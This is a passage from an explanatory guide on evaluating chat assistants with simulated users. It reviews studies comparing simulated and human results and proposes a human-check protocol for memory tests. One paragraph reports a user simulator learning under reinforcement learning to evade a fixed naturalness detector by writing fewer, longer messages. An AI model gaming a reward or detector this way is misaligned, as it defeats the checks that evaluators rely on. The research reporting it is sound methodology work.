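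With UserLM as the user, GPT-4o's score on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. This could mean that realistic users are harder to help, but some of the drop may have occurred because UserLM left out requirements that GPT-4o needed. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) later found that UserLM conveyed only 64% of its task's requirements on average, compared with 96% for real users.

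Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, to fix this. They started with a model trained on real user messages and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score for each attempt. The score for a conversation was

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the user conveyed, and termination rewards ending the conversation at the right time. Quality is 0 if the user copies the task description, repeats a message word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise, so any of these faults makes the whole score 0.

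A small detector model measured naturalness by classifying whether messages came from a real user. When the detector stayed fixed during training, the simulator learned to evade it within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

In one evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counted as valid if it passed a quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task, and at least one of three detectors classified it as real. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% for UserLM, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for the real conversations.

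Evading one detector out of three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of only 9.4% of being real. The equivalent figure before the reinforcement learning was 25.3%, so the extra training made the simulator better at its task but easier for a specialised detector to identify.

Validity also fell from 91% for tasks with one requirement to 13% for tasks with seven. The Istanbul traveller has more than seven facts to convey, so a tester who left the whole conversation to UserLM-2.0 would probably have to discard most of the results. With the fixed schedule, the model would choose only the wording, but this combination is untested.

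### Effects on a memory or topic test

None of these comparisons measured how unrealistic simulated users affect scores for context retention or topic continuity. The effects in this table are therefore inferences, and not all of them make the test easier.

| Compared with real users, many simulated users | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Reveal more in the first message | Easier, because the assistant has fewer later details to add to its answer, although the details are further from a late probe |
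| Repeat details more often | Easier, because the assistant can use the repetition instead of the original message |
| Write much longer messages | Harder, because each detail has more text around it, unless they also state it more plainly |
| Invent personal details | Less reliable, because the answer key doesn't contain them |
| Praise more | Easier if the praise repeats a detail ("a vegetarian place sounds great"), but harder if it replaces a complaint that would have reminded the assistant |
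| Make fewer spelling mistakes | Slightly easier, mainly for memory stores that search for exact words |

The first two differences have the best evidence. Gul and colleagues found that real users revealed 56% of their requirements in the first message, compared with 70% to 77% for two prompted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Laban and colleagues' experiments with shards suggest that this gap matters, since models did much better when they received all the details at once.

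Real users also often repeat themselves. They came back to 38.8% of their requirements at least once, and a third of their messages contained nothing new. Prompted models repeated between 41.8% and 64.9% of their requirements, while UserLM-2.0 repeated 39.0%, very close to the figure for real users.

A simple calculation shows how repetition could raise a memory score. Suppose the traveller mentions her diet again just before a probe with probability $r$, and the assistant then always passes. Without the reminder, it passes with probability $p$. The expected pass rate is

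$$r + (1 - r)\,p.$$

For an assistant with $p = 0.5$, a repetition rate of 38.8% gives a pass rate of 69%. GPT-5.6 Sol's repetition rate of 52.4% would raise the pass rate to 76% without any improvement in the assistant's memory. The real effect is probably smaller, because many repetitions don't come just before the detail is needed.

By the same calculation, the Istanbul traveller's schedule, which forbids repetition, would give a pass rate of 50%. This schedule tests whether the assistant can retain the diet without reminders, but it probably overstates how often real users would run into the problem. To estimate that, a tester could run a second version in which the traveller repeats details about as often as real users do. Comparing the two versions would also show how much repetition affects the score.

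There is less evidence about changes of topic. A simulator with one goal will probably stay on that subject, which would give an assistant fewer chances to wrongly carry old details into a new one. realsim can't show whether real users change the subject more often, because Liu and colleagues removed such changes from the real conversations. If someone planned a trip to New York for four turns and then asked about something else, the researchers kept only those four turns.

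*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) takes the whole conversation into account. Its judge gives a lower score to a simulated user who works on one task when the real user worked on several, or who combines several of the real user's follow-ups in one message. To test topic continuity, the tester could also count how often users change topic or return to an earlier one in a sample of real logs, note how many of these shifts they announce with a phrase like "switching gears", and plan the simulated conversations to match.

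## Comparing simulated results with human results

Suppose assistant A passes a memory test in 82% of conversations with simulated users, and assistant B in 74%. The tester could conclude that A would also pass about 82% of the time with people (the *level*), that A would do better than B with people (the *ranking*), or that people would run into a mistake A made with simulated users, such as using an outdated budget (a *fault*). Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, if both assistants failed 15 percentage points more often with people, the ranking would still be right but the level would be wrong.

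Comparisons of user behavior, such as realsim, can't settle any of this because they don't include assistants' scores with human users. A few studies do include these scores, but for abilities other than memory.

### Tutoring and writing

The most favourable evidence comes from Dou and colleagues, who had crowdworkers talk with nine assistants and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users with the same assistants and rated the new conversations. For each task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, by assistant and by one of three difficulty levels (in maths tutoring) or three document types (in writing). With a plain prompt, the rank correlation between the groups' simulated and human ratings was 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70.

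The correlation depends heavily on how many conversations go into each average:

| Compared | Tutoring: no profile | Tutoring: profile | Writing: no profile | Writing: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last row, which gives the rank correlation, is the relevant one for someone choosing between assistants. There, the profile seems to make the tutoring result worse, lowering it from 0.97 to 0.88. For nine assistants without ties, the rank correlation is $1 - \sum d^2/120$, where $d$ is the difference between an assistant's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 4 at a correlation of 0.97, as they would if two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and to 14 at 0.88. The drop therefore amounts to a difference of a few places, which is weak evidence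 that profiles do any harm.

The correlations in writing are low because people gave seven of the nine assistants an average between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven is largely chance. The Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences, was 0.86 even for the most basic simulator, probably because its ratings separated the weak Phi-3 models from the rest.

Single conversations are hard to predict because people also differ from one another. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. Their ratings differed by more than a point in 56% of these cases, and in 35% only one of them reached the right answer.

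Some of the error comes from the rater rather than the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations, its ratings of the 27 groups correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Also replacing the human users with simulated ones lowered the correlation by a further 0.06 for tutoring and 0.19 for writing.

However, the profiles may make the simulators seem more accurate than they would be in practice. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to predict. A profile describes how the user takes feedback and expresses emotion, and a student may sound frustrated because the tutor is bad, so the profile may reveal something about the rating. Someone testing a new assistant would have no such conversation from which to extract a profile.

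The study gives little support for using simulated students to estimate people's absolute success rates. After tutoring by GPT-4 Turbo, 65% of people gave the right final answer, compared with 84% of simulated students. With Phi-3 Medium, the figures were 79% and 51%. The problems were not all the same, and each figure rests on only 33 to 50 conversations, but errors of this size in both directions would be hard to correct for.

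### A good ranking from poor individual judgements

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four assistants and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, based on a survey the person had filled in. The simulated users put the assistants in the same overall order as the people did, and the assistants' strengths estimated from the two groups had a correlation of 0.98. A random order of four assistants would match the people's order one time in 24.

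The twins nevertheless predicted their own person's ranking poorly. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.11. A twin therefore ordered about $(1 + 0.11)/2 \approx 55\%$ of pairs as its person did, compared with 50% for guessing. Between people's own ratings and rankings in the same trial, $\tau$ was 0.57, which means about 78% of pairs were in the same order.

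Both results can be true because averaging over many people cancels random errors. If each of 1,855 simulated rankings had an independent 55% chance of putting the better of two assistants first, the majority would almost certainly be right.

Averaging across simulated users doesn't cancel an error they all share. The twins ranked the assistant listed first best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last best in 7.2%, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the positions, so this bias hardly affected the overall ranking, but it could have decided the result if the positions had been fixed.

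### Success rates in customer service

The less favourable studies measure whether an assistant completes a task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in the 165 shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, with three conversations per task. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, up to 77.8% of the time, but less often with the four models trained to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower scores to those four models' trouble following a complex role, so a lower score doesn't mean a simulator is more realistic.

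The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and some simulators came much closer. To measure this, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|,$$

the average gap between simulated and human success, weighted by the number of tasks $n_b$ in each group. (The name, expected calibration error, comes from tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.) The gap between different batches of people was 8.1 points. It was also 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 33.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best simulators therefore predicted success about as well as another group of people did.

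All the people talked to the same assistant. The study is therefore good evidence of how simulated and human results compare for that assistant, but it provides no evidence about whether simulated users would rank several assistants correctly.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also combine their measurements in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\bigr).$$

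The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how the user gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the model's and people's ratings of the assistant, expressed as a percentage of the rating scale.

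The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while one batch of people compared with the others had 92.7. But a simulator with a high index doesn't necessarily predict success well. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 and a gap of 17.2 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gap of only 8.1 points but an index of 60.3, because it behaved so differently from people. Success is one of the index's six parts, so GPT-5.1's nine extra points of error lowered its index by only 1.5 points.

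Rare behaviours, however, can have a large effect on the index. When a prompt told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The model became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people. Its emotional messages fell from 1.3%, the same as for people, to 0.7%, and this drop alone lowers the score on that measure from 100 to 70. The gap in success also grew from 18 to 29 points, so the prompt affected more than the index.

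This is consistent with the tutoring result, where profiles helped, because those profiles described particular users, while this prompt gave every customer the same habits.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) later tested the index and other existing measures. They planted ten faults in simulated users and checked whether the measures gave the faulty users lower scores. The faults included approving broken work, ignoring the user's requirements and favouring one assistant. The index's behavioural part detected none of the ten, the measures from Dou and colleagues detected six, and the paper's own measures detected all ten.

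That comparison somewhat favours the new measures. A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if any one of them did, so a larger set had more chances than a single index. The critics also designed their measures in response to these gaps, and their conversations were about building apps, documents and other products, not customer service. The result still matters for memory tests, because a simulated user that drops its own requirements leaves the assistant with less to remember, and the index may not detect this.

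The two groups agree on the main practical point, that studies should report the parts separately. *UXBench Pro* (2026) does so because a simulator can sound like a user without behaving like one. The critics compared six simulators and found that no single one was best at ranking assistants, at resembling users as a group and at preserving an individual user's goals. The index is still in use, for example in *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains new simulators.

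### Simulated users as raters

A simulated user can also fill in the survey after the conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had already taken part in and rated. On a three-step scale for whether the assistant seemed human, its ratings were 1.11 steps higher than people's on average. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, yet it was slightly less likely than people to consider the task complete. Both rated the same conversations, so the difference can't come from simulated users being easier for the assistant to deal with.

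Training may help simulators rate assistants more as humans do. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had simulators rate the assistant after each turn of the human conversations from Dou and colleagues. Ratings from simulators trained to predict users' feedback correlated better with the human ratings than ratings from prompted models did.

People's opinions also differ from automatic checks. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the τ-bench conversations that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Either the person or the check can be wrong, since a customer may overlook an incorrect entry and some of the benchmark's answer keys contain errors.

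For a memory test, ratings from real or simulated users are a poor substitute for checking facts. In MemUse, real users were no more satisfied with a companion that recalled far more, so a high rating doesn't show that an assistant remembered anything.

### Which people?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant. Changing only the model that played the customer raised the success rate from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two assistants are tested with different simulators, a nine-point gap between them may therefore be due entirely to the simulators.

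They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five runs simulated users had succeeded in, from zero to five. American participants succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks at the hardest level, where simulated users had always failed, and in only 39.0% at the level where simulated users had succeeded three times out of five.

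Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. If simulated users complete a task 30% of the time, they have a 17% chance of failing five runs in a row. The levels defined by no successes or only successes therefore include some tasks that got those results by chance. Rerunning the simulator on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the gap is real.

The six levels also give simulated users an average success rate of exactly 50%, which makes the group results easy to compare:

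| Group | Success (%) | Average gap from simulated users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall level of success in simulation was almost exactly right, because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated level was more than ten points too high. The difference between the two dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

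The study is also one of the few with evidence about faults. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The assistant alone was to blame in 48.9% of the simulated failures but in only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was usually at fault. Some of those users may have misread an assigned task, which is less likely when people pursue their own goals. Even so, a tester who counts only simulated failures could misjudge what goes wrong most often in real use.

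### Customers who are not going to buy

The people in both τ-bench studies were role-playing, and asked for the refund or the flight because their instructions told them to. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real customers. An AI sales agent had tried to sell parents a Chinese matchmaking service in 2,790 conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment.

Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points and had a model write the parent's next message. A judge model then rated both the real and the simulated message on a five-step scale from resisting to ready to buy. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked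 about the price.

The results don't fully support the paper's title. The share of messages from people who seemed ready to buy was 4.3% in both sets, so the simulated parents did not buy more often, and some of them did refuse. The method also can't test whether a simulated customer would leave the conversation, because every comparison needs a real message and there were none after a parent stopped answering.

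Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient removed most of the average error. It still showed slightly too much interest when playing parents who didn't pay (0.10 steps) and too little when playing those who did (0.19 steps). Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. But a simulator that isn't told who will pay should make this kind of error even if it imitates parents perfectly on average, because parents know more about their own intentions than they reveal in the conversation. A tester can put the decision in the simulated user's private information, for example that the Istanbul traveller gives up after two bad suggestions.

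### Why the results don't contradict each other

Only two studies, one by Dou and colleagues and one by Kirk and colleagues, had people use several assistants, so the favourable results about rankings come from them. The two τ-bench studies each had people use a single assistant and found errors in the simulated estimate of its performance. Chen compared single messages, so averaging could not hide errors. The tasks also differ. A simulated student who is too polite may barely change a tutor's rating, but a simulated customer who volunteers an order number saves the assistant a step.

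If simulated users repeat details more often than real users do, memory scores can be too high even when they rank assistants correctly. As before, an assistant always passes a probe if the user has repeated the detail, and otherwise passes with probability $p$. With real users, who repeat details 39% of the time, assistants with $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$ score 94% and 70%. With simulated users, who repeat them 52% of the time, the same assistants score 95% and 76%. The order is the same, but both scores are too high and the gap between them falls from 24 points to 19.

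This works because both assistants benefit from the same amount of repetition. Suppose instead that assistant A ($p = 0.5$) keeps asking users to confirm their details. Patient simulated users do so 80% of the time and real users 30%, so A scores 90% with simulated users and 65% with people. Assistant B ($p = 0.7$) doesn't ask for confirmation, and both kinds of user repeat details 40% of the time, so it scores 82% with either. Choosing the assistant with the higher simulated score would now mean choosing A, which does worse than B with people.

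Chen found that 75% of simulated parents weighed up the purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real parents, but the two groups hardly differed after a neutral question. An agent that pitches more often would therefore look better in simulation than it is.

None of these studies measured context retention or topic continuity. The survey in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* asked people what information the assistant had forgotten, but the paper's index doesn't use their answers. It is therefore still unknown whether tests of memory with simulated users give the same scores, rank chatbots in the same order, or find the same faults as tests with humans. A tester who wants to claim any of these has to check it against human results.

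### A human check for memory and topic changes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases. For two assistants and a bank of scenarios like the Istanbul trip, the check could work like this:

1. Choose 165 scenarios that cover every type of probe, changes of topic and returns. Use earlier simulated runs to balance easy and hard ones, but don't use those runs again in the comparison.
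2. Recruit 165 people from the groups the assistant serves. Each has two conversations about different scenarios, one with each assistant, in random order and without knowing which is which.
3. Give each person a list of facts and then one step at a time, such as "You need a restaurant for the first evening." Don't mention that the test is about memory. People write in their own words and may repeat a fact, complain or leave.
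4. Run the simulated user five times on each scenario with the same versions of both assistants.
5. Score all the conversations in the same way, without telling the judge which users were real. A person reads every failed probe and a sample of the passed ones, and notes whether the user or the assistant caused the failure.

The number 165 comes from the claim about levels. The tester wants to show that the simulated and human scores differ by less than 10 points. Suppose a conversation counts as a pass if the assistant passes every probe, and that the true pass rate is 80% with both kinds of user. If the results are independent and each scenario has $R$ simulated runs, an 80% chance of showing this requires

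$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,(0.16 + 0.16/R)}{0.10^2}$$

scenarios. That is about 275 with one simulated run each and 165 with five, so cheap simulated runs can replace some expensive human conversations. For two assistants, the check needs 330 conversations. At the 20 minutes and $20 an hour of Dou and colleagues, they would cost $2,200 before platform fees.

The tester should fix the decision rules in advance:

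- *Level.* Use the simulated score as an estimate for people only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 10 points of zero. Otherwise, report the human score.
- *Ranking.* Accept the simulated order if people's results point the same way and the 95% interval for the difference between the assistants excludes zero.
- *Fault.* Accept that people encounter a fault once a reader has confirmed a case in which the user supplied the information and the assistant caused the failure.

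Suppose A passes 82% of the simulated conversations and 76% of the human ones. The 90% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about 0 to 12, so the simulated pass rate fails the check. The tester therefore reports the human result of 76%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 82%. B passes 74% with simulated users and 60% with people. If A and B had different results with people in 35% of the scenarios, the interval for A's 16-point lead with people runs from about 7 to 25. The ranking therefore passes, although A's lead with simulated users was only half as large.

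With that much disagreement between the assistants, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 13 points. A three-point lead in simulation is too small to confirm this way. Comparing only two assistants also can't show that a simulator ranks assistants well in general, since guessing gives the right order half the time.

When only a third of the scenarios test for a fault, each assistant has 55 relevant human conversations. If the fault appears in none of them, it could still occur in about 5% of such conversations.

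Some people will take the task less seriously than others, and removing them can bias the comparison. An automatic check in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher had considered good. Terse or confused users are probably the most likely to be wrongly excluded, and simulators also imitate them worst. The tester should therefore write the exclusion rules beforehand and report the results with and without the excluded conversations. The tester should also keep people who leave early in the results and report how many probes they never reached.

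The scheduled steps make sure every person reaches a probe, so the check can't measure how often memory matters in ordinary use. In MemUse, for instance, only 1.4% of user turns explicitly involved an earlier session. Estimating that frequency requires logs from people who had their own reasons for talking to the assistant.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant can make this mistake | One transcript with a simulated user, after a person has ruled out a simulator error |
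| People run into this mistake too | A confirmed case with a person, or logs that contain one |
| The new version does worse on this test than the old one | Paired runs with the same simulated user and judge |
| People would do better with A than with B | A human comparison in which A leads and the interval excludes zero |
| This simulator can rank new assistants | Human and simulated scores for several assistants, including some that nobody used to adjust the simulator |
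| The assistant passes about 80% of these tests with people | A human sample, or a simulated score that has passed the check on levels |
| It works equally well for different groups of users | A separate human sample from each group |
| Users meet this mistake in 2% of their conversations | A random sample of real logs |
| Better memory makes users more satisfied | Ratings from people who use the assistant for their own purposes, with the memory set-up assigned at random |
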